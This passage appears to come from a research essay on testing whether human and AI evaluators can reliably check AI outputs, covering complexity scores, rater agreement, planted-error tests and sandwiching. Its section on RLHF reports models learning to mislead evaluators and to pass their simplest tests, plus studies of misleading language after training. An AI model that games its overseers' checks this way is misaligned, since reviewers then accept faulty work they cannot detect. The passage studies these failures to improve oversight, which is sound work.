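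In some trials the wrong tone had a third pitch that appeared nowhere else in the sequence. Participants caught 96% of these, and each extra unit of complexity worsened the combined measure by only 5 milliseconds, compared with 51 for ordinary errors. They could notice the new pitch without knowing the pattern. A complexity score for AI outputs might likewise predict whether reviewers miss a subtle fault in the logic, but not whether they notice a call to a function that doesn't exist.

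### Programmers and code

The broadest test of code metrics, *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019), gave a negative result. Its 63 participants, most of them students and 13 of them professional developers, each read up to eight Java methods from a set of 50. They said whether they understood each method and, if so, answered three questions about it. The researchers compared the 444 evaluations with 121 measures of the code's size, branching, readability and documentation, and of the reader's experience.

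No metric had a correlation stronger than 0.16 in either direction with any measure of understanding (Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 to 1). One of the two correlations that reached 0.16 was the opposite of what would be expected, with participants giving fewer correct answers about methods with more coherent wording. Combining the metrics helped a little, but the best model still misclassified a third of the cases when it predicted whether a participant would answer at least two of the three questions correctly. Part of the reason is that a score computed from the code alone can't capture differences between readers, and results varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person.

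Participants said they understood the method in about 69% of the evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they said they understood it but then got at least two of the three questions wrong, so roughly three in ten claims to understand were mistaken. These cases are the most dangerous in a review because the reviewer has no reason to ask for help. Only two metrics correlated with these cases, and only slightly (0.11 and 0.10).

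Cognitive Complexity, a metric SonarSource introduced in 2017, did better on some measures. It adds one point for each loop or branch, and further points for nesting. Three loops in a row score 3, while three nested loops score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) pooled ten earlier studies with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 evaluations. Scores correlated with how long people took and how hard they rated the code, but the results for correct answers were mixed. Correctness matters more for a flag, because an engineer who reaches the right verdict in an hour is still within a ninety-minute limit.

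Surprisal from language models has also had mixed results on code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Casalnuovo and colleagues in which programmers were slower and less accurate on higher-perplexity versions of code that did the same thing. This is some of the best evidence for surprisal, because the experiment measured accuracy and kept what the code does constant.

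Abdelsalam and colleagues used brain recordings from 24 programmers who read short pieces of Java. Some contained "atoms of confusion", small, valid idioms that often mislead people, such as adding 3 to a variable and increasing it in the same expression. The researchers compared the highest perplexity within each fragment with a brain response that follows unexpected input. The correlation was 0.47 for confusing fragments and 0.05 for their clean counterparts. They also searched for confusing code using peaks in perplexity, which flagged 46 of the 72 known atoms but also 27 of the 72 clean counterparts. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024), which reports the original experiment, found that participants took slightly longer with the confusing code, averaging 12.2 seconds compared with 11.2 for the clean code.

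The signal largely disappears for whole functions. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) reused Scalabrino's 50 methods and added 20 functions whose output students had tried to predict. The correlation between perplexity and the rate of wrong answers was 0.18 for the methods and 0.26 for the functions. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which would require about 0.28 and 0.44 with so few items, but a weak relationship may exist. They also examined 171 changes that reviewers had requested to make code easier to understand. The old version had the higher perplexity in 47% of the pairs, slightly below chance.

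One reason is that a few tokens dominate the score. A rare name, an unusual number or an odd split by the tokenizer can have a perplexity thousands of times higher than its neighbours without confusing anybody, and a longer function has more chances to contain one. Another reason is that people disagree. For 25 of the 50 methods, between 40% and 60% of answers were correct. Dropping such items did not fix the problem, and the result then depended on the model. With one DeepSeek model, the correlation between median perplexity and difficulty was 0.25 for the remaining methods and −0.64 for the remaining functions. The second figure covers only 12 functions and may be a fluke, but validating the model on the methods alone would not have revealed the negative correlation.

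### Errors at the chessboard

In chess a computer can supply the right answer, so researchers can count errors instead of measuring hesitation. *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge* (Biswas and Regan, 2015) measures a position's difficulty by how a chess engine's evaluation of the moves changes as it searches deeper. Budget-indexed depth similarly records the gain from each extra unit of computation. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses endgames that computers have solved completely, so there is no doubt which moves are mistakes. Features of the position, such as the share of available moves that are blunders, predicted errors better than the player's skill or the time available. By contrast, in Scalabrino's study the reader mattered at least as much as the code, so results about the relative importance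 of evaluator and output do not transfer between domains.

The successful measures of difficulty describe the choice that the player faces. Description length would not help here. Writing down a six-piece endgame takes about 60 bits, six for each piece's square and four for its type, so an endgame that any club player can win and one that grandmasters fail to win can have almost the same length.

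*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) trains neural networks to predict human blunders from the chess position, without a theory of difficulty. It defines a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. The data contained three ordinary moves for every two blunders, a far higher share of blunders than in real games, so a network's accuracy on this data is not its accuracy at predicting blunders in real games. The approach also needs an enormous supply of human decisions with known right answers, which exists for chess but not for novel proofs or business plans.

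### Most of the evidence concerns understanding

Participants in the reading studies did not have to decide whether a text was true. The programmers explained what code did or predicted its output, but did not judge whether it met its users' needs. Muñoz Barón and colleagues mention that some researchers test comprehension by having people look for bugs, which is closer to review, but most of the code results here come from questions about the code's behaviour. The chess players chose their own moves rather than looking for flaws in moves that someone else proposed.

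Only Planton's participants had to detect errors in material they were given, and they had just heard the correct version many times, whereas a reviewer has no correct copy of the patch for comparison. The direct evidence that a complexity score predicts failures of checking therefore comes only from sequences of at most 16 tones. The other studies make it plausible that difficult material causes mistakes, but anyone who wants to use a score to flag outputs has to test it against reviewers' actual verdicts.

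### How to validate a stand-in model

The two Go engineers each have ninety minutes to decide whether a patch can charge a customer twice. Testing whether a score predicts their mistakes requires patches from the same kind of codebase with known correct verdicts, including some with planted errors. The engineers judge these patches under the same conditions as a real review, including the tools and time limit. The number of patches matters more than the number of verdicts, since twenty opinions on one patch are still evidence about only one patch. If the true correlation between the score and the error rate is 0.3, about 85 patches give an 80% chance of detecting it. If the correlation is 0.2, the same chance requires about 194 patches, so a study with 50 will probably miss a weak but real effect.

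The candidate stand-ins should include weak models as well as the strongest one available, and each should receive the documentation that the engineers have. The reading studies show only that size is a poor guide to which model will work best, not that a small one will. Researchers also have to choose a layer and a way to combine the token values, such as the total, median or peak. Five models, four layers and three ways of combining tokens give 60 possible scores, and about three of them would pass a 5% test by luck even if none were any good. Researchers should therefore make all these choices using one part of the patches and test the winning score once on the rest.

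Length needs separate treatment. Longer patches take more bits to encode and more time to read, so the total code length will probably predict failure even if it adds nothing to a line count. Dividing by length does not fully solve the problem. As Rong and colleagues point out, long functions have more chances to contain an extreme token, and that affects averages and peaks. Planton and colleagues avoided the difficulty by testing each length in its own experiment. Patches vary too much for that, but one can fit two models to the verdicts:

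baseline: log-odds of a wrong verdict = a + u + b · log(length)

full: log-odds of a wrong verdict = a + u + b · log(length) + c · score

Here u allows for one engineer being more error-prone than the other, and a, b and c are constants estimated from the data. The score is useful only if the full model assigns higher probability than the baseline does to the verdicts on patches not used in the fitting. Oh and Schuler made the same comparison for reading times. The baseline should also include any other easily measured predictor, such as the number of branches or whether the engineer has worked on that service before.

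The test has to use wrong verdicts as its outcome and record time separately. Suppose engineers take seventy minutes on patches with high scores and forty on the others, but make equally few mistakes on both. The score then predicts effort, and a flag based on it would take patches away from engineers who can judge them well. Passing a faulty patch, rejecting a sound one and running out of time also need separate models. Engineers who distrust unfamiliar code may reject more sound patches as the score rises but miss no more faults, and a single error rate would hide this. Recording the kind of fault in each patch would also help, since the third-pitch errors hardly depended on complexity.

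A score that passes this test has passed it only for these engineers, this kind of code and this source of patches. The Chinese reading data show that a result can reverse when only the text and its readers change. A new version of the AI system is also a good reason to repeat the test. If it writes in a more conventional style, its patches will get lower scores but may contain just as many faults, which the engineers may find harder to notice because the code looks familiar.

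## Measuring disagreement between evaluators

We can compare two people's verdicts on a plan even when nobody knows whether the plan is good. We can therefore measure disagreement on the outputs that most need flagging, whereas we can test a complexity score only on outputs whose correct verdicts are already known. Disagreement is easy to misread, though, because people disagree for many reasons besides difficulty.

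### Collecting the verdicts

At least two evaluators with the same stated budget judge each output without seeing each other's verdicts or knowing who or what produced it. They answer one fixed question, such as whether a patch can ever charge a customer twice. If the question were "Is this patch good?", one engineer might judge correctness and another style. Before any discussion, each evaluator records a verdict of accept, reject or "I cannot tell", a confidence from 0 to 100%, and a sentence or two of reasons. Evaluators who run out of time need a separate code to record that, because a larger budget might let them reach a verdict.

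Deleting model names is not enough to hide an output's source from graders. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study that compared AI models' work with that of human professionals, removed model names from the files. Graders may still have recognised some models by their style, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

### Cohen's kappa

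Suppose engineers A and B judge 100 outputs, with these results:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 70 | 10 |
| A rejects | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 outputs, so the observed agreement p_o is 0.80. But each engineer accepts 80% of the outputs, and two people who accepted 80% at random without reading anything would often agree too. They would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the expected agreement p_e is 0.68. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement the evaluators closed:

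κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. With only 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.15 to 0.60.

The same table can come from very different evaluators. Suppose 60 of the outputs are plainly sound and both engineers accept them, but neither has any idea about the other 40, so each engineer tosses a coin for every one. On average they will both accept 10 of the 40, both reject 10, and split on 20, which gives the table above, with every rejection due to luck. Two competent engineers who understood all 100 outputs but applied different standards to 20 of them could also produce this table.

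An "I cannot tell" option separates these cases, provided the engineers use it honestly. The guessing engineers would both choose it for the same 40 outputs. If we count it as a third verdict, their kappa is 1, although they could not judge 40% of the outputs. If we drop those outputs, only the 60 that both accepted remain. Observed and expected agreement are then both 1, so kappa is undefined (0/0). We therefore have to report the rate of "I cannot tell" answers alongside kappa.

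Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the engineers had both accepted 40 outputs, both rejected 40 and split on the other 20, ten each way, they would still have agreed on 80%, but expected agreement would be only 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60. This makes it hard to compare kappas from batches with different shares of faulty outputs, so it's best to publish the full table of counts. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two evaluators, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing verdicts and graded scales.

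### Why evaluators split

Evaluators may disagree because one was careless, because the question is ambiguous, because they value different things, or because they are unable to judge the output. Only inability to judge is a reason to flag it. Four follow-up tests help to tell these causes apart:

| Cause | Same evaluators regrade later, with more care | Someone rewrites the question more precisely | Written reasons | Stronger experts join |
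|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Split mostly disappears | Little change | One evaluator missed something obvious | They side with the careful evaluator |
| Ambiguous question | Split remains | Split mostly disappears | Evaluators answered different questions | They split too, until someone rewrites the question |
| Different values | Split remains | Little change | Evaluators agree on the facts but weigh them differently | They split too |
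| Inability to judge | Verdicts change at random, or stay wrong | Little change | Vague, or about surface features | They agree, for reasons others can check |

In the coin-toss example, each engineer who regraded the outputs would reverse about 20 verdicts, half of the 40 guesses. Engineers with different standards would reverse almost none. Careless engineers would also reverse some, so the engineers need enough time and a reason to concentrate during the regrade. If the verdicts still change at random, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

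Some disagreements come from the way verdicts are recorded. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for invalid test questions, distinguishes ambiguous wording and wrong answer keys from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but not "4.00". It also found answer keys that treated constant-rate depreciation as linear, with a fixed sum lost each year, when it is exponential. If two evaluators disagreed on such a question, a line of working from each would show why.

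The test with stronger experts is the most informative, but it is also the least often available, because at the edge of human knowledge there may be nobody stronger to ask. If the best experts disagree, their reasons are the main evidence left, and it may help to have someone judge the specific claim on which they differ.

### Expert graders in GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals who set the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. Graders from the same occupation saw the request, any reference files and unlabelled pieces of work. They ranked the pieces and gave written reasons. For the main results, each model attempted each task three times, and three people compared each attempt with a human professional's version.

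A grader's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, or $86 at median wages. A professional took about 404 minutes, or $361, to do the task from scratch, so a review cost roughly a quarter as much as the work.

Patwardhan and colleagues gave each grade a score H of 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better, and 0.5 for a tie. They measured agreement between two graders as the average of 1 − |H1 − H2|. Agreement was 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between human graders and an automated grader based on GPT-5. The measure doesn't correct for chance, so two graders who chose winners by tossing coins would average 50%. The researchers considered kappa and similar statistics less suitable because the scores are ordered, but weighted kappa and the ordinal form of Krippendorff's alpha are designed for ordered scores.

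The study also found that agreement was highest for the weakest models. Stronger models' work might be harder to judge, but chance could produce much of this pattern. GPT-4o beat the human professional in 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5 in 39%. If we ignore ties, two graders who picked winners at random at those rates would agree 78% of the time on GPT-4o and 52% on GPT-5, a drop of 26 points without either reading the work. Testing whether experts judge less reliably as models improve would require a chance-corrected figure for each model. It would preferably use tasks with a right answer, because when a model's work is about as good as the human's, disagreement may be the correct result.

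Differences in taste probably contributed too, since the graders considered style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. When other experts reviewed a sample of the cases that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of their ratings.

### Two committees for the same paper

The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice tested how much reviewers agree. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the 2014 experiment, in which they sent 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment from 2021, in which they duplicated 10% of submissions at random without telling the committees. Each paper's two committees had different reviewers and different area chairs, who run the discussion and recommend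 a decision.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers compared | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

If the organisers had rerun the process, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. The 2021 counts give a kappa of about 0.35. This is slightly high because the analysis counts as agreements 118 of the 882 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers and kappa is about 0.31.

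Some of the disagreements involved borderline decisions. Area chairs recorded whether each decision was firm or could move up or down. Disagreement fell from 23.0% to 16.0% when Beygelzimer and colleagues treated a reject as consistent with a borderline accept, and a borderline reject as consistent with an ordinary accept.

Few of the splits seem to have involved a definite error. The organisers accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw, and they rejected only four papers for such a flaw. In a separate survey, co-authors who ranked their own joint papers disagreed about a third of the time, although they presumably understood the work. Much of the disagreement is therefore probably about what makes a paper valuable, and a kappa of 0.35 doesn't show that the reviewers couldn't follow the papers.

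The experiment also shows that raw agreement can be misleading when verdicts are rare. Of the 882 papers, one set of committees flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22, with three in common. Raw agreement was 96%, but kappa was only 0.11. Anyone who asks evaluators to flag the few outputs they cannot judge will face the same problem.

On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions, each unanimously. So even when three or four reviewers agree, another group can unanimously disagree with them. Discussion within each committee did little to bring the two committees closer. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 at the end.

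### Agreement on a wrong answer

Suppose both Go engineers see that a patch labels each payment request with an idempotency key, which lets the payment provider recognise and ignore repeated requests. Both accept the patch without noticing that the code creates a new key on every retry, so a customer whose connection drops can still pay twice. The engineers agree, are confident, and would give the same verdict next week, but both are wrong because they relied on the same reassuring feature.

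GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level science, suggests how large this effect could be. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who had or were working towards a PhD in the field answered 65% of its 448 questions correctly, or 74% after discounting errors they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent over 30 minutes per question on average and could search the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

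This rough calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard and that people answer independently. If wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, two experts will choose the same answer 46% of the time, and two non-experts will do so 26% of the time. But if all the non-experts' errors fall on one tempting option, two non-experts will agree 55% of the time, more often than two experts do, even though each non-expert is still right only 34% of the time.

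GPQA no longer measures much about leading AI models. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* puts the top score at 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its main index in September because models had saturated it, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls it "clearly saturated". Experts scored 65%, but comparing this with 96.3% is unfair because the experts' score covers all 448 questions, while the Diamond subset contains only questions that both experts got right.

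AI models may also choose the same wrong answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identified six GPQA Diamond questions, out of 165, on which weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones tended to choose the same plausible option, which the answer key marks as wrong. The analysis assumes that the key is right, but the stronger models' answer could be the correct one on some of these questions.

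When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, they are often right. *From Small to Large* (2026) examined medical questions that all 12 of its models missed. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer. An audit found the key wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative in 59 of these cases. The audit upheld the key in the other 35, so at least eight models apparently agreed on a wrong answer in each. The auditor was itself an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, and may share some of the errors it was looking for.

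### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that its organisers chose because leading AI models failed them. Every question passed human review, with one to three reviews in the first round and a further approval in the second. But *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the question writers, explains that reviewers mainly checked whether questions followed the guidelines. They did not have to verify each solution in full, so their approval was weak evidence that the answers were right.

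FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. About 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole exam, based on audits in which students from leading US universities fully solved samples of 200 questions. A targeted review of health, biology and chemistry questions found a rate of about 18%.

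Part of the gap between 18% and 29% comes from the rule for combining verdicts. If one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, the 18% rises to 25%. The organisers prefer several reviewers and a reply from the question's author, because in several cases one reviewer knew of something decisive, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. A majority vote before that reviewer spoke would have reached the wrong verdict, so a lone dissent with a specific reason deserves a follow-up even when the panel's agreement is high.

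In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged the problem, answer and explanation separately, several AI models attempted each question, and the researchers' own experts made the final decision. They confirmed 668 questions without changes. For questions that seemed repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections before a final ruling. This produced 1,143 revised questions, some of which needed changes only to the explanation. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, in some cases because experts could not resolve their disagreement.

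The share of uncertain cases varied by subject. Among the questions that failed the first round, experts judged 36.8% of the mathematics answers wrong and 59.6% right, which left few undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they left roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers undecided. This is partly because the researchers set aside questions from subjects where they thought a correct answer was hard to establish. Even so, a split over a mathematics answer usually means that someone has made a mistake that further checking will find, while in the other subjects further checking may not resolve the disagreement.

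On text questions where Zhai and colleagues had changed the problem or the answer, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. The researchers take this as evidence that errors in the exam had made the models seem less able than they were. That is probably right for many questions, but AI models also helped to check the answers and suggest repairs, so some of the gain could come from revisions that brought the answer key closer to the answers models tend to give.

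### When AI judges agree

Large panels of AI evaluators are cheap, but their errors may be correlated. In *Not Self-Decidable* (October 2026), Rhodes tested whether models can tell which rules a fixed procedure can check and which need judgement. A few lines of code can check "Keep logs for twenty-four months", but not "the disclosure is adequate". Four models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) classified 832 such conditions from six sources, producing about 22,000 labels over several versions of the instructions.

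On clear cases, kappa between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o and Llama had the lowest kappa. GPT-4o called 41 of the conditions checkable and Llama called 145, but 39 of GPT-4o's 41 were also on Llama's list. Given those totals, the highest possible kappa was 0.23. The two models seem to have largely agreed about which conditions were the most checkable but disagreed about how checkable a condition had to be to count.

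Agreement between the models was less reliable on 73 conditions from the rules for an AI agent that handles credit. All four models called too many of these conditions checkable. GPT-4o made this mistake on 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, compared with 1% in the regulatory text. When all four models agreed that a condition was checkable, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% on the agent's rules. One rule forbids the agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without the customer's explicit consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so looking it up, which seems enough to check the rule, would only show what the agent recorded.

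Rhodes also tried a more precise question, with a decision procedure and worked examples. The share of conditions on which the models split fell by 31 percentage points for the EU AI Act and 20 for FINRA. On the 71 conditions that became unanimous, the new verdict was right 57.7% of the time. The original majority vote had been right on 49.3% of the same conditions, but answering "checkable" every time would have been right on 74.6%. With a different but equally correct set of worked examples, the models became unanimous on a partly different group of conditions and were right on 75.9% of them. A fall in disagreement after a question is rewritten is therefore not enough to show that ambiguity caused the disagreement. One also has to check whether the new consensus is correct.

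Repetition was no better as a test of ability. Rhodes asked a model five times to extract the facts needed for a check, and the consistency of its answers did not separate checkable conditions from those that needed judgement. Only 20 conditions reached this test, but the result fits the idempotency-key example, where the engineers would repeat their mistake. Rewording was more informative for some models. After a neutral rewording, Claude Opus reversed 33% of its labels on borderline conditions but only 5% on clear ones.

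These results have limits. Another language model supplied the "correct" labels for the regulations. Only 24 of the agent's conditions needed judgement, so the error rates for those are imprecise. Rhodes argues that the models' disagreement was not appropriate humility, partly because they gave firm answers, but the instructions did not allow them to hedge. An "I cannot tell" option would have tested this directly. The four models are also well behind the best of late 2026, although a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added did worse, wrongly calling 92% of the agent's judgement conditions checkable.

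Adding that fifth model did not change the unanimous set on either the regulations or the agent's rules, so the larger panel removed none of the seven errors on which the original four had agreed. Rhodes' panel could have been tested on a few planted conditions with known answers that depended on fields the agent fills in itself, which would have exposed its mistakes despite the agreement.

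## Measuring how accurately and at what cost people check

Planted errors can expose shared mistakes in a panel of people as well as in a panel of AI models. They also measure most directly whether people can check a given kind of output. An experimenter mixes outputs that contain planted errors with sound ones and asks evaluators to accept or reject each one within a time limit. The detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that evaluators reject, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs they reject. Repeating the test with different time limits shows how both rates depend on the time allowed.

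### Detection and false alarms against time

Suppose a group of engineers reviews patches under four time limits, with these results:

| Time limit | Faulty patches rejected | Sound patches rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40% | 10% | 1.03 |
| 45 minutes | 60% | 22% | 1.03 |
| 90 minutes | 70% | 31% | 1.02 |
| 180 minutes | 90% | 31% | 1.78 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), is a standard measure in psychology of how well people tell two kinds of thing apart:

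d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero, whatever share of the patches they reject. In the table, the engineers catch far more faults at 90 minutes than at 15, but only because they reject more of everything. They don't get better at telling faulty patches from sound ones until they have three hours. A plot of detection alone would have hidden this.

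The two Go engineers may pass at most 5% of faulty patches and reject at most 10% of sound ones, which requires a d′ of at least 2.93. The engineers in the table have a d′ well below that at ninety minutes, so the patches would warrant a flag.

No engineer should judge the same patch twice, because people remember what they found. The experimenter therefore assigns patches to time limits at random. The experimenter also tells engineers the limit before they start, since someone with fifteen minutes will read differently from someone with three hours. Asking for a provisional verdict every fifteen minutes would require fewer patches, but an engineer who has already written "accept" may be reluctant to change it.

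These tests need many patches. To show with 95% confidence that engineers miss fewer than 5% of faults, they must catch all the faults in 59 faulty patches, or all but one in 93. To show with the same confidence that they reject fewer than 10% of sound patches, they must check at least 29 sound ones and accept them all. Even an engineer who makes no mistakes must therefore check 88 patches, which takes 132 hours at ninety minutes a patch and tests only one time limit.

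### Sandwiching

Measuring how accurately people check outputs requires someone who knows which outputs are correct. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses tasks where a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts score the result at the end. This puts the ordinary people in the position everyone would be in with a model stronger than any human, except that experts can still catch their mistakes.

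Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model that often made mistakes. One set of questions came from specialist exams (MMLU), and the other was about short stories of about 5,000 words (QuALITY). Participants had five minutes to consult a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

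| Percentage of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The people and the model together did better than either alone, but the participants' confidence didn't reliably indicate when they were wrong. When the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the answer was right 88% of the time on the stories and 81% on the exams. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

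The experiment was small and easier than the real problem. Each task had five participants, and the researchers dropped the best one from each group because that person outperformed the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which is impossible when nobody knows the answer. The experiment used an answer key in place of experts, whereas in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), non-experts direct a model on tasks such as software development and experts then evaluate the output.

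Sandwiching stops working when no stronger expert exists, but people with more time can be a partial substitute. On the story questions, the "experts" were readers with no time limit. An organisation could likewise give a few reviewers two weeks with a patch and use their verdict to score colleagues who had ninety minutes. This measures the effect of limited time, but it can't reveal a fault that the reviewers would miss however long they had.

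Researchers can also use real outcomes instead of expert judgment as the standard, and the outcomes sometimes show that the experts' judgment was unreliable. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing predicted the results of 50 A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and a majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Their high-confidence predictions were right 49.3% of the time. If researchers had used these practitioners as the experts in a sandwiching study, they would have scored everyone else against answers no more accurate than guesses.

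Splitting a task into smaller questions may produce questions that an expert can answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some of these questions will still be matters of judgement on which experts disagree, such as how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming. Splitting the task still helps if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

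### Training a model on human approval

The same evaluators can become less accurate when the model changes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well on an automatic imitation of human ratings. In the study, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a story, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which.

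| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All verdicts wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward built for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general-purpose reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often. In the first row, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of two-way choices, which is worse than chance. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after the training (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not reduced their effort.

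The model's training plausibly explains the programming result. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, its faulty programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while before training they usually failed the first one. The new programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, which made them harder to check by reading.

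Later work has seriously weakened the claim that ordinary RLHF causes this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model for the story questions never saw the story. It could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model in training also had little to learn except how to sound convincing, because it saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question.

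Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general-purpose reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original training. They did not repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model. They did find that the original setup had cut off about a third of the programming problems. That setup also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled with.

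The measurements on people still hold despite this criticism. Evaluators given three or ten minutes accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained models, whatever made those models persuasive. But the claim about normal training now lacks good support. No one has tested whether the 28% of answers that the repaired model still got wrong were more convincing than its wrong answers before training.

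*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some independent support. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common in a test based on a marketplace. Satisfaction and misleading language can therefore rise together, but the study does not measure how often people reach a wrong verdict.

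Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the errors that arose in the new experiment. Human reviewers may also do well on planted errors and badly on those an AI system makes by itself, so a test should include natural errors that someone found later, such as bugs that reached customers.

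### Training a model only to be correct

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for right answers and not for human approval. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. The main study collected 15,983 judgements from 75 people, four of whom the researchers excluded because they did no better than chance.

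Accuracy may have dropped because evaluators found the later solutions confusing, or because those solutions were longer and evaluators ran out of time. Testing only with a 45-second limit cannot separate these causes. The instructions also told evaluators to guess if time ran out, which adds noise to the verdicts on long solutions. Testing at two and five minutes as well would help separate the causes, because if length were the whole problem, accuracy on the long solutions would rise to match accuracy on the shorter ones once everyone had time to finish.

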